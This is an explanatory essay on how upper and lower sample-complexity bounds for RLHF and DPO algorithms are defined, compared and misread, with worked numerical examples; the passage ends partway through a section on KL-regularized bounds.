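# Upper and Lower Sample-Complexity Bounds in Comparisons of RLHF Algorithms

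## How RLHF algorithms learn from comparisons, and how their need for data is counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy, a rule that picks an output for each input, using people's judgements of its outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error with numerical rewards, which somebody has to specify in advance. For many tasks nobody knows how to specify the reward, but people can tell which of two attempts is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

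Human judgements take time and money to collect, so theorists study how many an algorithm needs. They give upper and lower bounds on this number and often use them to rank algorithms. Two bounds are comparable only if they concern the same kind of problem and count the same thing, and bounds in this literature may differ in either respect.

### From one comparison to a reward

In one round of RLHF a language model receives a prompt and produces two responses, and a human labeller picks the better one. The labeller gives no score. To get from choices to scores, most of the theory assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and the difference in reward sets the odds of the choice:

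$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers $y_1$. If the rewards are equal, the labeller is equally likely to choose either response. The labeller chooses the better response about 55% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.2, and 99.3% of the time when they differ by 5. A single comparison therefore gives little information about which response is better when the difference is near zero. The curve flattens at large differences, so increasing the difference from 5 to 6 raises the probability only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, and comparisons cannot be used to determine the absolute level of the reward.

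All this is a fairly strong assumption about people. Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one option is far better. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) cites experiments in which people preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern that no reward function can produce.

### Two-stage RLHF and DPO

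Two-stage RLHF first fits a reward model, usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training adjusts the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. In the second stage a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise the learned reward minus a penalty:

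$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and is zero when the two agree. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the KL penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the output. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards responses that the reward model overrates. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give the example of a model that fills its answers with bold type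 and emoji.

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Its effect is easiest to read from the exact solution of the problem, in which $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

If the reference policy gives two responses equally often and one has a reward higher by 1, the best policy gives the better response 52.5% of the time with $\beta = 10$, 73% with $\beta = 1$, and 99.995% with $\beta = 0.1$. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with $\beta = 0.02$.

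The notation for the penalty coefficient varies between papers. Rafailov and colleagues write it as $\beta$, while Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) write it as $\eta$ in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Zhao and colleagues multiply the penalty by $1/\eta$, so their $\eta$ is the inverse of $\beta$, although their list of contributions still calls it the regularization coefficient. A data requirement proportional to $\eta$ in their paper therefore means that a weaker penalty requires more data. A reader who used the earlier paper's definition of $\eta$ would wrongly conclude that a stronger penalty requires more data.

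Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is expensive to compute, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But it is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the labeller's choice in terms of the policy alone. DPO gives each response the score

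$$s(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is the reward that the policy implies, without the constant. It then fits the policy by minimising the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Training raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, most strongly on the pairs that the current policy ranks the wrong way round. The loss has no separate penalty term. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the KL constraint enters implicitly, through the reference policy in the denominator of the score. DPO thus shares both the objective and the preference model of two-stage RLHF. In practice it is simpler, because the language model does not have to generate new responses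 during training.

### Offline data, online collection and coverage

Standard DPO learns offline, from a fixed set of comparisons, and collects no new ones during training. An online algorithm collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses as it trains, and a hybrid algorithm starts with an existing dataset and adds to it. Xiong and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 2, whose developers started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons, kept them in the training data throughout, and added new human judgements in rounds. InstructGPT is closer to offline, because most of its comparisons were of responses from the model before reinforcement learning, though some were of responses from later versions.

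Papers use "online" and "offline" differently. Zhao and colleagues list PPO as the leading online algorithm, because it generates new responses as it trains. Xiong and colleagues use the term "offline PPO" when the reward model is trained on a fixed dataset. The second usage is more helpful for measuring how much human feedback an algorithm needs, since PPO can keep generating responses without any new human judgements.

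Whether fixed data is good enough depends largely on coverage, which is how well the data-collecting policy samples the responses that a good policy would give. If the best answer to a prompt turns up once in a million samples, labellers will probably never see it, and then no fitting method can learn from their choices that it is good. Xiong and colleagues argue informally that DPO would need an infinite dataset, covering every prompt and response, to be sure of reaching the best policy. The reward model in two-stage RLHF has the same weakness. Christiano and colleagues saw the effect in experiments where they gathered all comparisons at the start of training. Their agent for the game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys.

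### The settings of the theorems

The simplest setting is the bandit, in which the learner chooses among $A$ actions, each with an unknown average reward. With preference feedback, it chooses two actions and learns which one the human prefers. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees a context, drawn at random, and the reward depends on both the context and the action. This is the usual model of RLHF for language models, with the prompt as the context and the whole response as one action. Ouyang and colleagues call their training setup a "bandit environment" because each episode ends after one response. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length, so a bound that grows with $A$ is not useful for a language model.

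In an episodic Markov decision process, each episode lasts $H$ steps. At every step, the learner is in one of $S$ states and takes one of $A$ actions, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities unknown to the learner. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the human typically compares two trajectories. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) calls a method model-based if it learns a model of this process and model-free if it does not, though some RLHF papers also use "model-free" to mean that a method has no reward model.

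When there are too many states or actions to list, theorists describe the reward using features. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights. A table with a separate reward for each pairing of $S$ states and $A$ actions is the special case $d = S \times A$, so 20 states and 5 actions give $d = 100$. If three features are enough to describe what people want, $d$ is 3 regardless of the number of states.

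A policy is $\epsilon$-optimal if its expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at most $\epsilon$. A typical theorem guarantees an $\epsilon$-optimal policy with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Wang and colleagues measure the shortfall in reward alone, whereas Xiong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues measure it in the objective that includes the KL penalty, so the same $\epsilon$ means different things in their results.

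### Samples, queries and regret

Sample complexity is the number of data points an algorithm needs to find a near-optimal policy with high probability. Papers differ in what they count as a data point. Wang and colleagues count interactions with the environment, and use "query complexity" for the number of judgements requested from human evaluators. Zhan and colleagues count human judgements, and call this number the sample complexity of human feedback. In Zhao and colleagues' preference theorems, a sample is a pair of responses with a human label.

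The number of human comparisons and the number of environment steps an algorithm needs can differ greatly. Christiano and colleagues used roughly 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, or about 3,000 frames per comparison, to train an agent in the driving game Enduro to keep level with other cars. The agent needed the comparisons only to learn what people wanted, but it needed the frames to learn how the game works and how to steer. Zhan and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that the amount of human feedback their algorithm needs depends on the complexity of the reward and not on the environment's transitions. Their algorithm first explores without human feedback, then collects all its labels at once.

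Whether the number of labels or the number of interactions matters more depends on what each costs. For their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about \$36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with \$25 for computing. For a language model, an interaction means generating one response. Labellers ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, whose reinforcement learning then ran for 256,000 such interactions, scored by the reward model with no human involved.

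Even human judgements are hard to count. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank 4 to 9 responses at a time, and a ranking of 9 contains 36 pairwise comparisons. But comparisons from one ranking are strongly correlated, and when the team shuffled them as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. Most theorems count independent comparisons, and 36 comparisons from one ranking provide less information than 36 independent ones.

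Regret measures something else again: the total reward lost over all rounds of learning, relative to the best policy. If $V^*$ is the expected reward of the best policy and $V^{\pi_t}$ that of the policy used in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^* - V^{\pi_t}\big)$$

Regret adds up the losses from every round of learning, so a learner that loses 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds has a regret of 100. This measure makes sense when real users receive the responses. Sample complexity is the amount of data needed to reach a good final policy, so poor responses during early exploration matter only for the data they use. An algorithm may do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) treats regret and query complexity as separate quantities with a trade-off between them, and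 its algorithm requests a comparison only when there is high uncertainty about which trajectory the human would prefer. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove guarantees for both regret and the final policy, and reduce the number of queries by choosing informative comparisons in batches.

### Order notation

Theorists usually describe how the number of samples grows as the permitted error $\epsilon$ shrinks, leaving out constant factors, rather than give an exact number. Saying that an algorithm needs $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ comparisons means that $C/\epsilon^2$ comparisons are enough for some constant $C$. $\Omega(1/\epsilon^2)$ means that the number is at least some positive constant times $1/\epsilon^2$, and $\Theta(1/\epsilon^2)$ means that both bounds hold. Cutting the permitted error to a tenth multiplies the data by 100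 under $1/\epsilon^2$ growth and by 10 under $1/\epsilon$ growth.

The constants that order notation omits can reverse a ranking. Suppose one algorithm needs $1000/\epsilon$ comparisons and another needs $2/\epsilon^2$. The first has the better order, but it needs fewer comparisons only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.002. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, it needs 100,000 comparisons and the second needs 20,000.

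A tilde, as in $\tilde{O}(1/\epsilon^2)$, means that the bound also omits logarithmic factors. These grow slowly; for example, the natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9. But a factor of 9 is still a lot when each data point is a person's judgement, and some proofs drop several such factors at once.

Abstracts often go further and leave out whole variables. Zhao and colleagues, for example, state a sample complexity of $O(1/\epsilon)$ and explain in a footnote to their introduction that they have omitted every quantity other than $\epsilon$. Their full theorem for preference feedback also includes the KL coefficient, the coverage of the reference policy, the size of the reward function class and the range of the reward.

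## What an upper bound and a lower bound each say, and what may be inferred from them

Suppose one theorist proves that algorithm A finds a near-optimal policy from at most 1,000 human comparisons, and another proves that algorithm B does so from at most 5,000. These theorems don't show that A needs less data than B, because both are consistent with B needing only 500 comparisons. The conclusions they support depend on which algorithms and problems each bound covers.

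### The bounds in symbols

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be a class of problems, such as all bandits with $A$ actions and Bradley–Terry preferences. For a fixed error $\epsilon$, failure probability $\delta$ and definition of a data point, let $N_{\mathsf{A}}(P)$ be the sample complexity of an algorithm $\mathsf{A}$ on a problem $P$ in the class. This number depends on the hidden rewards, so nobody can know it in advance, and theorists bound it instead.

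An upper bound $U_{\mathsf{A}}$ concerns one algorithm and every problem in the class:

$$\text{for every } P \in \mathcal{P}: \quad N_{\mathsf{A}}(P) \le U_{\mathsf{A}}$$

An algorithm-specific lower bound $L_{\mathsf{B}}$ concerns one algorithm and at least one problem:

$$\text{for some } P \in \mathcal{P}: \quad N_{\mathsf{B}}(P) \ge L_{\mathsf{B}}$$

A problem lower bound $L$ concerns every algorithm, including those that nobody has invented yet:

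$$\text{for every algorithm } \mathsf{A} \text{ there is some } P \in \mathcal{P}: \quad N_{\mathsf{A}}(P) \ge L$$

In the last statement, the hard problem may be different for each algorithm. The stronger claim that a single problem is hard for every algorithm is false, because for any given problem there is an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns that problem's best policy. This algorithm needs no data on that problem, though it is useless on others.

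Write $N_{\mathsf{A}}$ for the largest value of $N_{\mathsf{A}}(P)$ over the class, which is the algorithm's worst case, and $N^*$ for the smallest worst case that any algorithm achieves. A minimax bound is a bound on $N^*$. The quantities then line up as follows:

$$L \;\le\; N^* \;\le\; N_{\mathsf{A}} \;\le\; U_{\mathsf{A}}$$

An upper bound for one algorithm is also an upper bound on $N^*$, but a lower bound for one algorithm does not imply a lower bound on $N^*$, since another algorithm may need fewer samples.

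An upper bound proved for a class of problems also holds for any subset of that class, and a lower bound also holds for any class that contains it. Neither may hold in the other direction. For example, a lower bound for arbitrary rewards may fail when the rewards depend on only three features, because the smaller class may not include the hard problem used in the proof.

### A worked example: 55% against 45%

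Suppose two responses to one prompt differ in reward by about 0.2, so that labellers prefer the better one in 55% of comparisons. How many independent comparisons does a learner need to identify the better response with at most a 5% chance of error?

For an upper bound it is enough to analyse one method, and the obvious one is a majority vote. The better response receives 55% of the votes on average, so the vote goes wrong only if its share falls at least 0.05 below that average. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of such a shortfall. For $n$ independent quantities between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls $t$ or more below its expected value is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. With $t = 0.05$, the error is at most 5% when

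$$e^{-2n(0.05)^2} \le 0.05, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{0.005} \approx 599.1$$

So 600 comparisons are enough.

A lower-bound proof must cover every possible method. The standard approach is a two-point argument, which uses two problems that produce almost the same data but have different right answers. For example, the first response might win each comparison with probability 0.55 in problem 1 and 0.45 in problem 2. The proof needs both problems because a method that always picks the first response is never wrong in problem 1 but always wrong in problem 2.

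The KL divergence measures how easily one comparison tells the worlds apart:

$$0.55 \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} + 0.45 \ln\frac{0.45}{0.55} = 0.1 \ln\frac{11}{9} \approx 0.0201$$

Divergences of independent comparisons add up, so $n$ comparisons give $0.0201\,n$. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality turns this number into a limit on what any method can do. For two probability distributions $P_1$ and $P_2$ and any event $E$,

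$$P_1(E) + P_2(\text{not } E) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|P_2)}$$

Let $E$ be the event that the learner names the second response. Then $P_1(E)$ is the probability of error in world 1, and $P_2(\text{not } E)$ is the probability of error in world 2. If neither exceeds 5%, their sum is at most 0.1, and therefore

$$0.1 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{-0.0201\,n}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 5}{0.0201} \approx 80.2$$

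Every method needs at least 81 comparisons. The proof makes no assumption about how the learner uses the votes, so it applies to both neural networks and simple counts.

For this small problem, we can also calculate how many comparisons are actually needed. The winning share has a standard deviation of about $0.4975/\sqrt{n}$, and a normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time. Setting $1.645 \times 0.4975/\sqrt{n} = 0.05$ gives $n \approx 268$. No other rule that fixes the number of comparisons in advance can guarantee a smaller error in both worlds than the majority vote, so any such rule needs at least about 270 comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality gives a number that is too high by a factor of 2.2, and the two-point argument gives one that is too low by a factor of 3.3.

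A learner that may stop early can do better still. If it keeps collecting comparisons until one response leads by 15 votes, it errs 4.7% of the time and uses about 136 comparisons on average. The figure of 270 applies only to learners that choose the number of comparisons beforehand. The lower bound of 81 also holds for the average number of comparisons, so it covers both kinds of learner.

All these numbers grow at the same rate as the choice gets harder. Write $\Delta$ for the amount by which the better response's winning probability exceeds one half. Hoeffding's inequality gives $\ln(1/\delta)/(2\Delta^2)$. The KL divergence is close to $8\Delta^2$ when $\Delta$ is small, so the lower bound is close to $\ln(1/(4\delta))/(8\Delta^2)$. With $\delta = 0.05$ the figures are:

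| Labellers' preference | Enough (Hoeffding) | True number, fixed in advance (approx.) | Unavoidable (two-point argument) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 40% | 150 | 65 | 20 |
| 55% to 45% | 600 | 270 | 81 |
| 51% to 49% | 14,979 | 6,760 | 2,012 |

Between the last two rows, the gap $\Delta$ shrinks to a fifth and each number grows about 25-fold. A theorist would say the bounds match in $\Delta$, although they differ by a factor of more than 7. Bounds that depend on several quantities may match in one and not in another.

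These bounds are instance-dependent because they depend on the gap in the particular problem. If the class contained every possible pair of responses, no finite number of comparisons would always identify the better one, since the gap could be arbitrarily small. If we allow an error of $\epsilon$, a learner choosing between two responses can ignore any reward difference below $\epsilon$, and the hardest pairs that still matter are those just above it. For small reward differences, the Bradley–Terry curve makes $\Delta$ about a quarter of the difference, so the number of comparisons grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, which is the simplest source of the $1/\epsilon^2$ in many RLHF theorems.

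### Where the ranking of upper bounds goes wrong

Written out in full, the argument that a smaller upper bound makes a better algorithm has these premises:

1. A needs at most $U_{\mathsf{A}}$ data points on every problem in the class.
2. B needs at most $U_{\mathsf{B}}$ data points on every problem in the same class.
3. $U_{\mathsf{A}}$ is smaller than $U_{\mathsf{B}}$.
4. B really does need more than $U_{\mathsf{A}}$ data points on some problem.

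These premises imply that A needs less data than B in the worst case. But a paper that compares only upper bounds has not proved the last premise. It has shown that A's requirement is between zero and $U_{\mathsf{A}}$ and that B's is between zero and $U_{\mathsf{B}}$, and these ranges overlap.

B's bound may be large because B needs many samples, or because the proof overestimates how many it needs. The majority vote shows the second case. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error rate of at most 5% from 600 comparisons. Chebyshev's inequality, which is older and cruder, uses only the variance of the votes and limits the chance of error to $99/n$, so it gives the same guarantee for the same method only from 1,980 comparisons.

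Upper bounds can even rank two algorithms in the wrong order. Let A be a majority vote that discards every second comparison, and let B be one that keeps them all. Analysing A with Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 1,200 comparisons, and analysing B with Chebyshev's gives 1,980, but A actually needs about 540 and B about 270. The mistake is easy to catch here because A obviously wastes data. Proofs about RLHF algorithms combine many such inequalities, and it is much harder to tell how much each one loosens the bound.

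Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward, are a longer-running case. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the basic method, REINFORCE, has an upper bound of $O(\epsilon^{-4})$ episodes, and that later algorithms lowered this to $O(\epsilon^{-10/3})$ and then $O(\epsilon^{-3})$. Here $\epsilon$ limits the size of the gradient at the final policy, which is a weaker guarantee than near-optimal reward. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, the first bound is 100 million episodes and the last is 1 million.

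The faster algorithms reuse data from an earlier policy and correct for the mismatch with importance weights, and most of their proofs assume that these weights have bounded variance. Paczolay and colleagues give a simple counterexample. When the policy draws its actions from a normal distribution, the weights have infinite variance if the new policy's standard deviation is at least $\sqrt{2}$ times the old one's. Those smaller bounds therefore covered a smaller class of problems, so the premise that both bounds concern the same class was also false.

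Paczolay and colleagues' algorithm achieves a sample complexity of $O(\epsilon^{-3})$ without the assumption. They also supply lower bounds, which the older comparisons lacked. An algorithm that receives gradient estimates for one policy at a time, as REINFORCE does, needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ of them. If it can receive linked estimates for two policies at once, the best possible rate is $\epsilon^{-3}$. Together these results would establish that the faster method needs fewer samples, but the lower bounds hold in a more general model, where the learner observes no states or actions and the rewards may depend directly on the policy's parameters. A lower bound for a larger class of problems need not hold for a smaller one, so the result does not carry over directly to ordinary reinforcement learning. Paczolay and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as evidence for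 a real separation.

### What does follow

Each row of the table applies only when its bounds concern the same class of problems, use the same measure of success and count data in the same way.

| Proven | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| A's upper bound is below B's upper bound | A has the better known guarantee | A needs less data than B |
| A's algorithm-specific lower bound is above B's | Nothing about which needs more | A needs more data than B |
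| A's upper bound is below B's algorithm-specific lower bound | A needs less data than B in the worst case | A needs less data than B on every problem |
| A's upper bound matches the problem lower bound | No algorithm beats A's worst case by more than the factor between the two bounds | B is worse than A |
| A's upper bound matches the problem lower bound, and B's algorithm-specific lower bound grows faster | A is optimal up to that factor, and B is not | B is worse at the amounts of data people use |
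| A's upper bound is below the problem lower bound | One of the proofs is wrong, or the bounds concern different things | A has beaten the limit |

The voting example can show how to prove that one algorithm is better than another. Let B be a vote that uses only every tenth comparison. By the two-point argument, B must use at least 81 votes, so it needs at least 810 comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the full majority vote needs at most 600, so the full vote is provably better. Chebyshev's bound of 1,980 exceeds 810 and would not prove this, so bounds can fail to settle a comparison even when one algorithm is better.

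A problem lower bound cannot replace the algorithm-specific one in this argument, because it applies to A and B alike. If A's upper bound matches it, A is as good as any algorithm can be in the worst case, up to the factor between the bounds. B may be just as good, even if nobody has proved it. To show that B is worse, someone has to find a problem on which B in particular does badly, as theorists have done for some optimistic online methods and for DPO.

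Even a sound proof that A beats B in the worst case shows only that A does better on the hard problem in B's lower bound. B may do better on other problems. For example, the rule that always names the first response is as bad as possible in the worst case, since no amount of data will make it reliable. But when the first response is the better one, the rule beats the majority vote because it needs no data. As a more serious example, an algorithm that assumes three features determine the reward can fail badly where the assumption is false and learn very quickly where it is true. Theorists design the problems in lower-bound proofs to be hard, and a company's actual prompts and labellers may look nothing like them.

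### Information-directed sampling and its rivals

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ranks RLHF algorithms by their upper bounds and then partly retracts the ranking. The paper's learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments, and updates it as comparisons come in. In each episode, it picks the policy that maximises expected reward plus a bonus for how much it expects the episode to reveal about the environment. It runs this policy and a fixed baseline policy once each, and a human compares the two trajectories.

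The algorithm of Qi and colleagues has regret at most of order $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithms, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps per episode and $T$ the number of episodes. In *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun proved a bound of order $H^{11/2}d^{17/2}\sqrt{T}$ for their algorithm, where $d$ is the number of features. Qi and colleagues compare the two bounds by replacing $d$ with $S \times A$, which they call a coarse substitution, and conclude that their own is better in $H$, $S$ and $A$.

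With 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the new bound is $1{,}000\sqrt{T}$ and the older one is about $3 \times 10^{22}\sqrt{T}$. If the reward per step is at most 1, no learner can lose more than 10 per episode. The older bound falls below that trivial limit only after about $10^{43}$ episodes, and the new one after about 10,000. The older bound therefore gives almost no information about how much reward Wu and Sun's algorithm would lose in any feasible experiment. The comparison does show that Qi and colleagues have a far more informative theorem. Their regret theorems cannot establish whether their algorithm is also better, because all of them are upper bounds.

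Qi and colleagues add that this is "not an apples-to-apples comparison", because they bound Bayesian regret while Wu and Sun bound frequentist regret. A frequentist bound holds for every environment in the class. A Bayesian bound holds for the average over environments drawn from the prior:

$$\text{Bayesian regret} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{environment} \sim \text{prior}}\big[\mathrm{Regret}(T)\big]$$

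A frequentist regret bound is also a Bayesian bound for any prior on the class, because an average cannot exceed a maximum, but a Bayesian bound need not be a frequentist one. Suppose a learner's regret is 10 in environments to which the prior gives 99% probability, and 10,000 in the rest. Its Bayesian regret is about 110, but its regret in any of the rare environments is 10,000. Qi and colleagues also point out that Wu and Sun's algorithm accounts for the number of queries to the human, whereas their own queries the human for a comparison in every episode.

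The bounds also differ in less obvious ways. Regret in the new theorem counts only the loss from the policy that the algorithm chooses, not the baseline policy's loss in the same episodes. If the baseline is worse than the best policy by a fixed amount, its loss grows in proportion to $T$ and eventually exceeds the whole bound. The theorem also assumes that the learner's beliefs converge to the true environment, and it adds a constant $T_0$ of unstated size. Some earlier bounds grow when the preference curve has flat stretches, which make comparisons uninformative. Qi and colleagues' bound has no such term, and they explain that the convergence assumption replaces it.

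Qi and colleagues also compare their bound with one for ordinary reinforcement learning, where Hao and Lattimore used information-directed sampling and proved a regret bound of order $H^2 SA\sqrt{T}$. The bound for learning from comparisons is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$, or 10 in the example above. If this difference reflected the algorithms themselves, a learner would do better with a single preference per pair of trajectories than with the rewards. Qi and colleagues instead attribute the improvement mainly to better proof techniques, which could also explain their advantage over Wu and Sun.

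### Matrix multiplication

Guesses about where the true answer lies between two bounds are unreliable, as the history of matrix multiplication shows. The textbook method for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ arithmetic operations, and for a long time people thought nothing could be faster. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that two-by-two matrices require eight multiplications, and found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method recursively to blocks of larger matrices lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

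Further work lowered it to 2.371339. The only lower bound was 2, which holds because an algorithm has to write down all $n^2$ numbers in the answer. Alman and Li (2026) noted that researchers often conjectured that the exponent was exactly 2, which would mean that the upper bound was loose and that better algorithms would close the gap.

In October 2026 OpenAI published algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25, and on November 24 it proved that no algorithm can have an exponent below 9/4. *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains that for every exponent above 9/4 some algorithm achieves it on all sufficiently large matrices, and that for every exponent below 9/4 none does. Better algorithms closed about a third of the old gap between 2 and 2.371, and the lower bound closed the rest.

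Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the lower-bound proof starts from networks that check a list for repeated entries. If the exponent were below 9/4, these networks could be compressed to less than the size the task requires. OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. The result also rules out the exponent of 2 that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claimed in a September preprint.

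These theorems count computing steps, not samples, so they have no bearing on how much human feedback an algorithm needs. They do not make computers faster either, as NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* points out. For a given method of multiplying matrices, anyone can count the operations exactly. Strassen's method applied twice to four-by-four matrices takes 49 multiplications. The only open question was whether some other method could do better, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. In RLHF, theorists usually have only bounds even for an algorithm they have completely specified, so they can be wrong about how good that algorithm is as well as how good the best possible one is.

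### The upper bound as a guarantee

One argument for ranking algorithms by their upper bounds is that a guarantee is useful even if nobody knows whether it is tight. A team that can collect only 600 comparisons, and has no evidence beyond the theorems, can be sure of success with a method whose bound is 600 but not with one whose bound is 1,980, even if the second method would actually succeed with 600. An upper bound can also be the first proof that a method works at all with finite data.

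This is a good reason to prefer A when one needs a guarantee. A has the better guarantee at present, but that depends on what people have proved so far and can change without anyone altering either algorithm. For example, replacing Chebyshev's inequality with Hoeffding's lowers the bound for the majority vote from 1,980 to 600 without changing the vote itself.

A guarantee also has to give a specific number before anyone can use it to plan data collection. The 600 comparisons are a specific number, but a bound of $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ with an unknown constant doesn't give one, and neither does a regret bound that includes an unspecified $T_0$. The guarantee also holds only if its assumptions do. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent votes, so if all 600 come from one labeller who makes the same mistake every time, they provide no more information than a single vote.

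## When upper and lower bounds match, and in which quantities

An algorithm's upper bound matches a problem lower bound when it is larger by at most a constant factor:

$$U_{\mathsf{A}} \le K \cdot L$$

An upper bound matches a lower bound when it is at most $K$ times as large for all values of certain named parameters in a stated range, such as every error $\epsilon$ below 0.01. $K$ must not depend on those parameters, although many papers allow it to grow logarithmically. Both bounds must also concern the same class of problems, use the same measure of success and count the same kind of data. The algorithm with the upper bound then needs at most $K$ times as much data in its worst case as the best possible algorithm does.

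The factor $K$ may depend on any parameter in which the bounds are not claimed to match. Suppose an algorithm needs at most $d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons to learn a reward with $d$ features, and every algorithm needs at least $d/\epsilon^2$. These bounds match in $\epsilon$ with $K = d$, but with 100 features they differ by a factor of 100. A claim that bounds match is therefore of little use unless it lists the parameters in which they match.

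### The bounds for KL-regularized RLHF

Zhao and colleagues describe their upper and lower bounds for KL-regularized RLHF as matching. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences, measure the shortfall in the objective that includes the KL penalty, and count labelled pairs of responses. Their $\eta$ is $1/\beta$, so a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. For $\epsilon$ below 1/256 and $\eta$ above 4, they prove that every algorithm needs, on some problem, a number of samples of at least the order

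$$\min\left(\frac{\eta \log N}{\epsilon},\; \frac{\log N}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the covering number of the reward class, the number of reward functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within a small tolerance. $\log N$ measures how much the learner has to find out. For rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ known features, it is roughly $d$ times a logarithmic factor.

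Their upper bound is for an algorithm that collects comparisons in two batches:

1. Draw $m$ pairs of responses from the reference policy, have people label them, and fit a reward model.
2. Compute the best policy for that reward model, with the KL penalty. This is the intermediate policy.
3. Draw $n$ more pairs from the intermediate policy, have people label them, refit the reward model to all the comparisons, and return the best policy for it.

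The result is near-optimal with high probability if the batches have sizes of order

$$m \sim \eta^2 D^2 e^{B} \log N, \qquad n \sim \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\, e^{B} \log N$$

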